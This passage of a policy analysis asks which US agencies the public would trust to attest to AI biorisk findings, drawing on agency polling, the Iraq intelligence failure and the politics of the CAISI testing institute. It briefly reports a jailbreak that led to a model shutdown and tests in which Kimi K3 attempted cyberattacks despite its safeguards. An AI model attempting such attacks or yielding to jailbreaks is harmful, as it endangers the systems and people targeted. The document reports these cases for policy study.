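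Bhattacharya's critics point out that the letter contained no new evidence. Sanders (2026), in *The NIH's bluff must be called over its ghostwriting probe demand*, urged the journal to refuse. The Los Angeles Times column presents the letter as the latest move in a personal feud, and quotes a warning that an NIH director has considerable power to hurt a publisher. His supporters reply that the emails have been public for some time and that the journal ignored them. The journal's rules call for authors to disclose a funder's role in preparing a paper, so the question is legitimate. But Bhattacharya is a poor person to ask it, for much the same reason that Daszak was a poor choice to investigate WIV.

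This dispute would affect how the public judged an NIH finding about an AI model. Many Republicans would see the NIH as an agency that had admitted its past mistakes, while many Democrats would see it as one that punishes scientists who disagree with its director. The NIH might also have more trouble producing the finding, since virologists who consider the campaign against "Proximal Origin" unfair may not want to serve on its panels.

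### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. The government published the policy on 28 July 2026, the day before Fauci's Senate hearing.

The policy bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Earlier rules relied more on lists of pathogens. Under the new policy, institutions must check all their life sciences research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Research that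 only might lead to one of the outcomes can still receive funding after further review, including by an independent body outside the funding agency. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The independent review addresses one of the main complaints about the Wuhan grant, that the NIH was judging work it had paid for. The broader definition makes it harder to avoid review on a technicality, but it leaves more to the reviewers' judgement. Two careful panels could disagree about what counts as a "substantial risk", and researchers will not know how strict the rule is until agencies apply it to real proposals.

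The policy also touches on AI. Wain-Hobson (2026) explains in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the policy generally exempts work that stays on a computer, but applies if the work produces a dangerous agent. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to follow developments where AI and biology meet. The group could give the NIH a reason to see evidence about AI models, though following developments falls far short of testing a model.

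Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against gain-of-function research for years, welcomed the policy mainly on its merits, while the conservative site PJ Media welcomed it as a break with Fauci. PJ Media's *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) treats a laboratory origin as almost certain and credits the new leadership with preventing a repeat. Supporters like these would probably take an NIH warning about an AI model seriously, because the agency has shown it will restrict dangerous biology.

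No poll seems to have measured what Democrats think of the policy. About half of them thought a laboratory origin likely in 2023, so they might like the policy more than the administration behind it, as they did with its advice on sugar. But they could agree with a ban on risky experiments and still not believe the NIH about evidence they could not see. To win them over, the agency would probably need reviewers whom Bhattacharya had not chosen.

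## Security agencies compared with public health agencies

The parties disagree about the FBI and the CIA at least as much as they do about the health agencies. Still, Republicans who resent virologists and Democrats who distrust Kennedy's health department might both believe a security agency, because biological weapons are part of its job and it did not close schools or change the childhood vaccine schedule. Security agencies can see more secret evidence than the health agencies but find it harder to publish what they learn.

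| | Public health agencies | Security agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Competence in biology | Broad, from laboratory work to outbreaks | Narrower, mostly in a few laboratories and specialist units, with more knowledge of attackers |
| Access to withheld evidence | Whatever developers or other agencies share | Classified intelligence on attackers, but developers' results only by agreement |
| Freedom to publish | They publish routinely, but political appointees can interfere | Secrecy is the default, and officials choose what to release |
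| Favourable views, autumn 2026 | CDC: 54% of Democrats, 41% of Republicans | FBI: 38% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans. Homeland Security: 22% and 70% |

### Biology, secrets and publication

The CDC and the NIH employ or fund far more biologists than any security agency. The military comes closest, because the Army has run a medical research institute for dangerous pathogens at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1969. The Department of Homeland Security set up a biodefence laboratory on the same base after someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. The FBI investigates suspected biological attacks, though the National Academies later found that its scientific evidence in the anthrax case could not identify the source on its own. CIA analysts study foreign weapons programmes, but mostly without direct access to the biological work.

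The health agencies' advantage may be shrinking. The CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, told a healthcare conference in autumn 2026 that staff morale was at an "all-time low", according to Government Executive (2026), a news site for federal managers. An agency that lost its specialists in dangerous pathogens would take years to replace them.

Security and public health agencies differ less in their access to AI developers' test results than they appear to. Security agencies' knowledge of attackers does not entitle them to those results. The federal task force that the NIH joined in 2024 also included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, so both kinds of agency had the same formal route to access. Security agencies do have more staff with the clearances needed to compare a model's answers with secret information.

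Health agencies normally publish their work, while intelligence assessments stay secret until someone senior decides to release them. The CDC has issued a weekly report on disease for decades, which outside scientists can read and criticize. But in January 2025 the new administration froze communications at the health department, and the CDC missed two issues of the report. The administration has also planned a nondisclosure agreement for all federal workers, and in November 2026 two Democratic members of Congress introduced a bill to block it. If the agreement went ahead, CDC scientists might have little more freedom to speak than CIA analysts.

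### Trust in the two kinds of agency

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (2026) reports a survey of 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October 2026. It found that 48% had a favourable view of the FBI and 47% of the CDC. Favourable views of the two agencies were split very differently between the parties, counting people who lean towards a party as its supporters.

| Share with a favourable view | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Movement of the partisan gap towards Republicans |
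|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | 57% | 22% | 41% | 70% | 64 points |
| FBI | 66% | 38% | 37% | 62% | 53 points |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 68% | 37% | 33% | 54% | 52 points |
| CDC | 78% | 54% | 33% | 41% | 32 points |

The FBI does no better than the CDC in the party that likes each agency less. Only 38% of Democrats view the FBI favorably, and 41% of Republicans view the CDC favorably. DHS does much worse than either by this measure. These figures measure how much people like an agency in general, not whether they believe any particular finding.

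Pew and KFF rank the political parties in the same order by their members' views of the CDC. The Harvard and de Beaumont poll, which reminded respondents who was running the agency before asking about it, found a different order.

Gallup instead asks how good a job each agency is doing, which produces lower figures. *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) reports that in September 2025, 74% of Republicans rated the Department of Defense excellent or good, compared with about 26% of Democrats. The figures were 73% and about 14% for DHS, and 51% and about 23% for the FBI. The Democratic percentages are calculated from the reported gaps between the parties. Ratings of the CDC were similarly low in both parties.

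The CIA's rating fell ten points in a year, to somewhere between 25% and 31%. Its partisan gap was not among the six largest, so it was probably no more than about 21 points. Its position somewhat resembles the CDC's in the same poll, in that neither party rated it highly. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies*, a February 2026 poll of 1,063 adult citizens, distrust of the CIA exceeded trust by ten points, a worse result than the FBI, DHS or the Department of Defense received.

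The public views the military more favorably than the Department of Defense. Kennedy and Kikuchi report that 75% of adults in Pew's October 2025 survey had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's best interests, almost the same as the 77% for scientists. In Gallup's poll the month before, only 48% gave the Department of Defense a good rating. The questions differ, but an Army scientist might still be more persuasive than a Pentagon spokesman.

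Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, would probably be less persuasive than either. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Trump, Key Administration Officials and Democratic Congressional Leaders* (2026), a November survey of 10,247 adults, 23% had a favourable view of him, compared with 40% for Kennedy. More than a quarter had never heard of Hegseth.

### Whether security agencies escape the party-control effect

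Pew Research Center's *Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound as Democrats' Views Shift* (2025) shows that in 2024, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to view DHS, the FBI and the health department favorably. By August 2025, Republicans were more likely to view all three favorably. Opinion of the CDC also improved among Republicans and worsened among Democrats, but Democrats remained more likely to view it favorably.

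The pattern predates Trump's second term. Pew's telephone surveys up to 2020 also found that people tended to think better of DHS and the Justice Department when their own party held the presidency, though the gaps were smaller. After Biden took office, Gallup (2021) found that Republicans' ratings had fallen since 2019 for all 13 agencies measured in both years, while Democrats' ratings of most of them had risen. By 2023, Democrats rated 15 of 16 agencies more highly than Republicans did, according to Gallup's *Government Agency Ratings Remain Largely Negative* (2023). In 2025, Republicans rated ten agencies much more highly than Democrats did, and Democrats rated only three significantly more highly.

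A president can override the effect, as happened with the FBI. Trump spent much of his first term attacking the bureau over its investigation of his campaign's links with Russia. In Pew's telephone polls, the share of Republicans with a favourable view of the FBI fell from 65% in early 2017 to 49% in July 2018, even though their party held the White House. An agency that reported something Trump disliked about an AI model might lose Republican support in the same way.

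Party control also can't explain the longer decline. Gallup's 2019 and 2025 polls both took place under Trump, yet Democrats rated every agency included in both polls lower in 2025, and Republicans rated only DHS higher. By autumn 2026 there were signs of Republican disappointment too, according to a Gallup poll described in *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that ratings of Defense, State and Justice had reached new lows. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports that only 26% of adults rated the CDC excellent or good in September, compared with 66% in 2003.

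Some federal agencies largely escape the partisan divide. In Pew's 2026 survey, 75% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans had a favourable view of the National Weather Service, and the gap had been about as small a year earlier. As a government science agency that issues warnings, the Weather Service has something in common with an attester. But people can check its forecasts against the weather they see, and they have no similar way to check a finding that a model gives no serious uplift. That may be one reason why reputation and party count for so much more with such findings.

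### The case for a security attester

A security agency already has the people, buildings and rules for handling dangerous information. A developer could show it the full transcripts of a biological test with less fear of a leak, and the agency could compare them with classified records of real weapons programmes.

Anthropic has let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, test its models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, and the two later built a filter for conversations involving it. Anthropic's staff could not have judged the most sensitive answers themselves, because they were not allowed to know the correct ones. Biology differs because much of the dangerous knowledge is in published journals, although the details of past weapons programmes are often still secret.

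Security agencies also know something about intent. Suppose testers find that a model can help a trained microbiologist past a difficult step. The importance of that finding depends partly on whether any hostile group has a trained microbiologist who is stuck there. The CDC usually wouldn't know. An intelligence agency might know, though its information on small groups is often poor, and a lone attacker may leave nothing to find until very late.

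It is less clear that this advantage would help an agency win the public's trust. The agency could say that it had compared the test results with secret intelligence, but it could not show anyone the comparison. People would have to trust what it said about the intelligence as well as what it said about the model.

### Iraq's biological weapons

US officials have asked the public to believe secret evidence about biological weapons before, with terrible results. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They judged that every key part of Iraq's biological weapons programme was active and that most of it was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. They also said that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agents.

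Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He showed drawings of the mobile plants and assured the council that solid sources supported everything he said. He was a good choice of messenger because Americans trusted him much more than President George W. Bush on Iraq, as Gallup had just found. But he could not check the evidence he was vouching for.

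The story of the mobile plants came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence officers that he had worked on the plants. The Germans passed almost 100 reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but would not let the Americans question him. Powell mentioned three other sources. One was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified as a fabricator in May 2002, but its warning did not stop others from using his reports.

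A Pentagon specialist who had met Curveball raised doubts shortly before Powell's speech. A CIA colleague answered that the war was going to happen regardless of what Curveball had said. CIA officers first interviewed Curveball in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and he could not explain the contradictions in his account. The agencies withdrew his reports that May, and in 2011 he told The Guardian that he had made the story up.

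Several inquiries worked out what had gone wrong:

- The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or lacked support in the underlying intelligence. It also found that the version released to the public had left out caveats that appeared in the secret one.
- The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in autumn 2004 that it had found no direct evidence of plans for a new biological weapons programme after 1996. Two trailers that the CIA had presented as mobile weapons plants were almost certainly for making hydrogen.
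- A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb wrote in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements on Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that politicians had forced analysts to change their conclusions, but said that they had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage doubt.

UN weapons inspectors had done better. They had less secret intelligence than the CIA but could inspect sites in person. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, looked for the mobile plants, and told the Security Council the following March that they had so far found no evidence of banned activity.

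Public trust suffered, though mostly along party lines. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought the Bush administration had deliberately misled them about Iraq's weapons rose from about three in ten in mid-2003 to half in spring 2005. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to think so. In a 2015 poll by Fairleigh Dickinson University, about half of Republicans still wrongly believed that American forces had found an active weapons programme.

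The damage to the CIA itself is less clear. Gallup's earlier question was about the administration. Twenty years later, 46% of adults rated the CIA excellent or good and 41% rated the CDC that highly, a difference within the margin of error (Gallup, 2023). Either the CIA had recovered or many people had blamed the politicians all along.

An attester for an AI model could fail in much the same way if it read only a developer's summary of the tests. It would be relying on someone else's account, as the CIA did with Curveball, whom the CIA had never questioned. If three agencies then endorsed the same summary, the public would hear three confirmations that all rested on one piece of evidence.

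There are reasons to expect the intelligence agencies to do better with AI than they did with Iraq. Evaluators can test a model directly, which they could not do with Curveball's claims, and a second team with clearances can repeat the tests. Rules adopted after Iraq also require the agencies to describe the quality of their sources and state their confidence. Their assessments of the origins of COVID-19, several of which they gave with low confidence, were more candid than what they published in 2002. But these reforms mostly help people who read the assessments, and most of the public would hear about them from a politician.

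### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump has put the government's work on AI risks under the head of its intelligence agencies. On 4 October 2026 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force named after Trump's preferred term for AI. One of its three vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

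The force's remit covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, infrastructure, finance and the water supply. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. It will also consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. It is due to work with agencies including the Pentagon, the Justice Department and DHS. The health department is not on the newspaper's list, which may be incomplete.

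None of the four leaders is known as a biologist. Clayton has an engineering degree and spent most of his career in corporate law and financial regulation, and Michael trained as a lawyer and was a senior executive at Uber, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. They could hire or borrow specialists, but Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the force will not be a research laboratory, so it would have to rely on tests that others ran.

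So far the force has announced its structure but published no findings on biology. After its first meeting, Clayton said that the president's science advisers, led by the investor David Sacks, would study AI risks with help from experts including Nobel laureates. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that the force has set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. The report is due in early 2027, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* says that the administration could then extend the force's work or move it elsewhere. A temporary body would be poorly suited to verifying future models.

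The force's other purpose, keeping the United States ahead in AI, is a bigger obstacle. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump gave it this task and that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal "the risk of not being first is high". If Clayton announced that a model gives no serious uplift, people could reasonably wonder whether he would have said so even if it did.

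The public might not fully believe an alarming finding from the force either. People who remember the Iraq war may suspect intelligence agencies of exaggerating threats, and one of the force's outside participants, Condoleezza Rice, was Bush's national security adviser at the time. In the earlier model, "serious uplift" got full weight because a biased attester would never announce it. Suppose instead that a biased attester is equally likely to announce either verdict, whatever the evidence, and the other numbers stay the same. A listener who thinks there is a 50% chance that the attester is independent then multiplies the odds of whichever verdict is announced by only about 2.3, which raises a 50% belief in it to 70%. An attester that could plausibly be biased in either direction loses the extra credibility that comes from speaking against its expected bias.

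Democrats have already criticised the force. Representative Lori Trahan said that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would protect anyone or was a public relations exercise. No poll seems to have asked whether the public would believe its findings, but Democrats' unfavourable views of the FBI and DHS suggest that they may doubt them.

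### Secrecy, authority and money

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, has long objected that treating AI as a national security matter brings secrecy. Its main concern has been the government's use of AI, for example in surveillance, where national security exemptions can shield systems from ordinary rules and public scrutiny. The objection applies at least as strongly to an agency that attests to test results, because intelligence agencies withhold results by default and health agencies do not.

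Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to find. Journalists and campaigners uncovered much of what the public knows about the NIH and EcoHealth through public records requests, but intelligence agencies can refuse far more such requests. Secrecy may protect an agency's reputation for a while, but if the truth comes out later, as it did with Curveball, people will learn about both the error and the concealment.

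The counterargument is that a security role brings authority and money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes this argument about the US institute, where officials have asked staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings on subjects such as bioweapons to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more funding. Companies may also be more willing to give evidence to a body that the president listens to.

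A badly funded attester may get the answer wrong. Money and access would improve its testing but would do much less to make the public believe the result. About six in ten adults have little or no trust in what the federal government tells them about foreign affairs, according to an AP-NORC poll described in Boston 25 News' *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues*, and the partisan gap in trust in government information is much wider than in Trump's first term. A security agency could probably contribute more by giving its intelligence to a civilian body whose staff have security clearances than by announcing the verdict itself, provided the body could publish its conclusion without the agency's permission.

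## The US AI testing institute after its renamings

The US institute already has much of what a civilian verifier of AI biorisk claims would need. It tests models before release and employs some of the government's best AI specialists. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, about two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans said Congress should establish it in law. That month, however, administration officials reportedly told the testing institute to stop publishing its assessments of models. It has had no permanent director since July.

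### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

The institute began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that it would work on reducing the risks of AI models and on watermarking, which helps people identify AI-generated material, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" from its name. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute's work still includes biology. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* assigns the institute to lead unclassified tests for national security risks, with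 a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The department did not define "demonstrable" and may have meant only to exclude more speculative dangers. A strict reading would create a problem in biology, where Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people who have basic training but has not established that it can. An institute that waited for proof might have nothing to report until someone had caused harm.

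Lutnick also gave the institute some jobs that have little to do with safety testing. It became the AI industry's main contact in the government. It would compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries and look for hidden back doors in the foreign ones. Abroad, it would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The institute got its third name in autumn 2026, when CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had begun calling AI "super intelligence" in September, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports, and federal bodies adopted the term. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its present title by the end of that month.

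### The events of 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the institute's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The administration had declared the company a supply chain risk after it restricted the Pentagon's use of its models. Transformer is a news site about AI policy, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work.

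Burns would have been judging his former employer's models, which was a reasonable objection to him. But Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI, so a past job with a developer doesn't seem to disqualify people in general. Chris Fall replaced Burns.

In May the Department of Commerce took down the part of its website that described the institute's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation. Two people familiar with the institute's work told Transformer that the testing was continuing.

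Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, creates a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, must develop a classified benchmark to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote in a letter to the White House that under the order, the NSA director decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments.

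The NSA director also decides which models pass the classified threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that one official will both set the standard and apply it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. She proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Contracts restrict these centres' outside business, so they don't depend on developers' money.

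The benchmark covers cyber capability, and neither Budd nor Liu describes an equivalent for biology. So although the order moved the centre of government testing away from the institute, it seems to give nobody the task of judging claims about AI biorisk.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which describes the Journal's account, the institute was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the institute already did.

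On 12 June the Department of Commerce, acting on evidence it did not disclose, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models worldwide within hours. The department restored access in stages and lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that officials had cited an undisclosed security concern and later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

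The institute seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and Fall was briefed on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence on the decision, and that senior officials and business leaders with access to the president mattered more. An attester could have told the public whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the shutdown, but the institute had reportedly just been told to stay silent.

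Fall left in July, after about three months. Accounts of his departure conflict. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) that Fall had "resigned". On the next page, he cited public reports that the White House had "ousted" both Fall and Burns. One of those reports, from the Wall Street Journal, appeared more than a month before Fall left. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) also says that Fall resigned. The evidence better supports resignation, though officials can resign under pressure. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director.

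On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who did not want to be named. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, so the extent of the arrangement remains unclear.

The institute has little money with which to resist pressure. The Associated Press reports a budget of $10 million a year, which comes from Congress. Transformer reports about $15 million for 2026 because it adds $5 million, half of a government technology fund loan spread over two years.

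### How complete the halt was

The Associated Press wrote in November that the institute had "stopped publishing its research". That is roughly right for its assessments of American models but too broad for its work as a whole.

| Date | Publication | Type |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek models | Test results, Chinese developer |
| November 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking | Test results, Chinese developer |
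| Early 2026 | Draft on automated benchmark tests | Guidance |
| May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Test results, Chinese developer |
| *June 2026* | *Reported instruction to stop publishing assessments* | |
| July 2026 | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Test results, Chinese developer |
| November 2026 | Draft on evaluating uplift | Guidance |

The institute was publishing mostly about Chinese models before it was told to stop. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, for example, it called the model the most capable from a Chinese developer but judged that it still trailed the leading American ones. Its most relevant publications for biology date from late 2024, under Biden, when it and UK AISI released joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biological capabilities.

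The clearest exception to the halt came on 23 July, six weeks after the reported instruction, when the two institutes released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They updated it in August. Kimi K3's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. The testers reported nothing about biology.

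Khanna described a narrower gap in the institute's reporting on Chinese models. He wrote that it had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, even though the administration's own AI plan called for it to research the subject and publish as appropriate.

Guidance on how to test models also continued. The institute had issued NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* before the halt. On 9 November NIST's cybersecurity programme released a draft on attacks against AI systems (NIST, 2026). The institute released its own next draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November. It is taking comments on this initial draft, numbered SP 2400-801, until 22 February 2027.

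Agreed methods would help in testing AI biorisk claims, because the result of an uplift test depends heavily on its design. Testers must choose whether to study beginners or trained biologists, which tasks to set, and what the comparison group may use. They also need enough participants, and the Boston trial had too few to rule out a substantial effect. If testers settled these choices publicly in advance, a developer would find it harder to pick the comparison that made its model look safest.

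But guidance on testing cannot show whether Mythos 5 gives serious uplift, which is the question an attester would have to answer. The institute does not seem to have published a biological assessment of any American model since the reported instruction in June, so the halt looks complete on that question.

### The administration's reasons and the replies from Congress

The administration has not published a full justification. According to the Journal, the instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

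The security argument has some merit. If a report showed that one model does unusually well on a dangerous biological task, attackers would know which model to steal or jailbreak. Even a summary as short as "the safeguards failed" can prompt people to look for the failure. Officials may also have wanted a pause while they decided which agency would test what, because the executive order had left this unclear.

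Neither reason requires the institute to stay silent indefinitely about every American model. It could withhold the tasks and transcripts but still publish its conclusion and how confident it is. A few days before Kimi K3's planned public release, the institute and UK AISI publicly reported in their assessment that the model's safeguards would not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. If officials could accept that disclosure, they could presumably accept a carefully worded statement about biology. They might answer that unreleased American models are more capable and that Kimi K3's weaknesses would soon have been obvious anyway.

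Budd was the first of these legislators to object, in a letter of 26 June that he alone signed. The letter asked officials to allow publication "to the extent possible", a softer request than the headline of the Office of Senator Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued mainly that open findings help American companies and warn people about unsafe Chinese models. He also supported the NSA's role in cybersecurity and wanted it to work with CAISI.

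The five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote on 3 August. They called the administration's treatment of advanced models opaque and unpredictable, and asked what part the institute played in it and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. On 13 August, Khanna asked more directly why officials had blocked the institute's model assessments.

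Republicans and Democrats thus asked for more openness in separate letters, for partly different reasons. Another Republican, Jim Banks of Indiana, wrote to the Treasury secretary in August about oversight of unreleased models (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). A coalition then asked the administration to release its framework for reviewing models, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Competition with China is a theme in most of the legislators' letters, but biological weapons barely appear in them. Politicians from both parties might therefore want the institute to publish and still disagree about whether to believe it on biology.

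### How each change could affect belief

The reactions of legislators and campaigners are on record, but the effect on the public is mostly guesswork because no poll seems to have measured trust in the institute before and after any of these events. Many people probably missed them. Even while Anthropic and the government were negotiating over the shutdown, most adults in Verasight's June survey didn't know enough about the dispute to have an opinion. A pause in technical reports from a small office would have attracted far less attention.

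The names probably matter least. Frequent renaming makes it hard to build a reputation, and someone who remembers a CAISI report may not realise that CAISSI is the same body. The latest name also contains "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Bernie Sanders's name seemed to put some Republicans off a proposal in Verasight's survey, and "super intelligence" might similarly put off some Democrats, though it is a much weaker cue than a politician's name. An experimenter could easily test this by attributing the same finding to the institute under each of its three names.

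The mandate could do more damage because it suggests which way the institute might be biased. A body that serves as the industry's contact point and opposes foreign regulation has an apparent reason to say that American models are safe. Under the earlier model of a suspected attester, listeners who suspect this bias would give less weight to a finding of "no serious uplift" but full weight to a finding of "serious uplift".

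Listeners may expect the institute's bias to differ by company. Consider a listener who is 50% sure that a model gives serious uplift and thinks there is an even chance that the institute is independent. If the administration favours the model's developer, a report of serious uplift would raise the listener's belief to 90%. But the administration has been openly hostile to Anthropic. If the listener thinks a politically controlled institute would always condemn an Anthropic model, the same finding raises belief to only 63%. A reassuring finding about Anthropic would then be more persuasive than an alarming one. The institute's reports on Chinese models have a similar weakness, since people expect an American agency to find those models inferior or unsafe. UK AISI's part in the Kimi K3 assessment reduces this problem a little, though Britain is a close US ally.

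Burns's removal and the informal reporting to the White House bear more directly on the institute's independence. Nobody has shown that officials altered any of the institute's findings. But any future director will know that the White House removed Burns within days, and so will the public if the institute ever issues an important verdict. Democrats seem likely to react more strongly, because their trust in other agencies has fallen under Trump. Some Republicans may find the institute more credible now that former Anthropic staff no longer lead it.

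The effect of silence depends on why people think the institute is silent. If officials have stopped all reports on American models, a missing report is no evidence about a particular model. If they release every reassuring finding and hold back every alarming one, a missing report means that the testers found serious uplift. If the testers are right 90% of the time, someone who initially thought serious uplift was 50% likely would then think it 90% likely, just as if the institute had announced the danger. Someone with the same starting belief who thinks the two policies equally likely would end at 63%.

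This reasoning applies only to people who know that the institute tested the model. The Department of Commerce made that harder to find out when it took down its page on the testing agreements.

Suppressing alarming reports is also less harmful than altering findings, because the reports that do come out are still worth believing. If officials rewrite some reports, people have reason to doubt all of them. The institute can't easily prove that nobody has edited its reports, particularly while its staff answer informally to the White House.

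Of the four changes, the halt in publication has the most certain effect, because people cannot believe a finding that the institute never announces. It would also be the easiest to reverse, since a later administration could start publishing again in a day. The loss of independence could last longer, because that administration would need years to show that it was not interfering with the results.

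### What a law could change

No statute sets out the institute's current duties, and neither developers nor other agencies have to act on its advice. In late June the House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the institute's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Lawmakers wanted to give it more, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST and give it more authority.

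A law of this kind would stop a hostile administration from quietly abolishing the institute, and Transformer suggests that the stability might help it recruit. But the White House could still replace the director and tell the staff not to publish. To prevent a repeat of June, Congress would also have to require the institute to publish an unclassified conclusion after each test, and limit who could delay publication and for how long.

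A fixed term for the director would help only if the president could not easily cut it short. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. Congress could try to allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Unlike that bureau, the institute does not regulate companies, so a court might treat it differently, but its independence would be uncertain until one ruled. Even an unprotected term would make an early dismissal more conspicuous and might oblige the White House to explain it.

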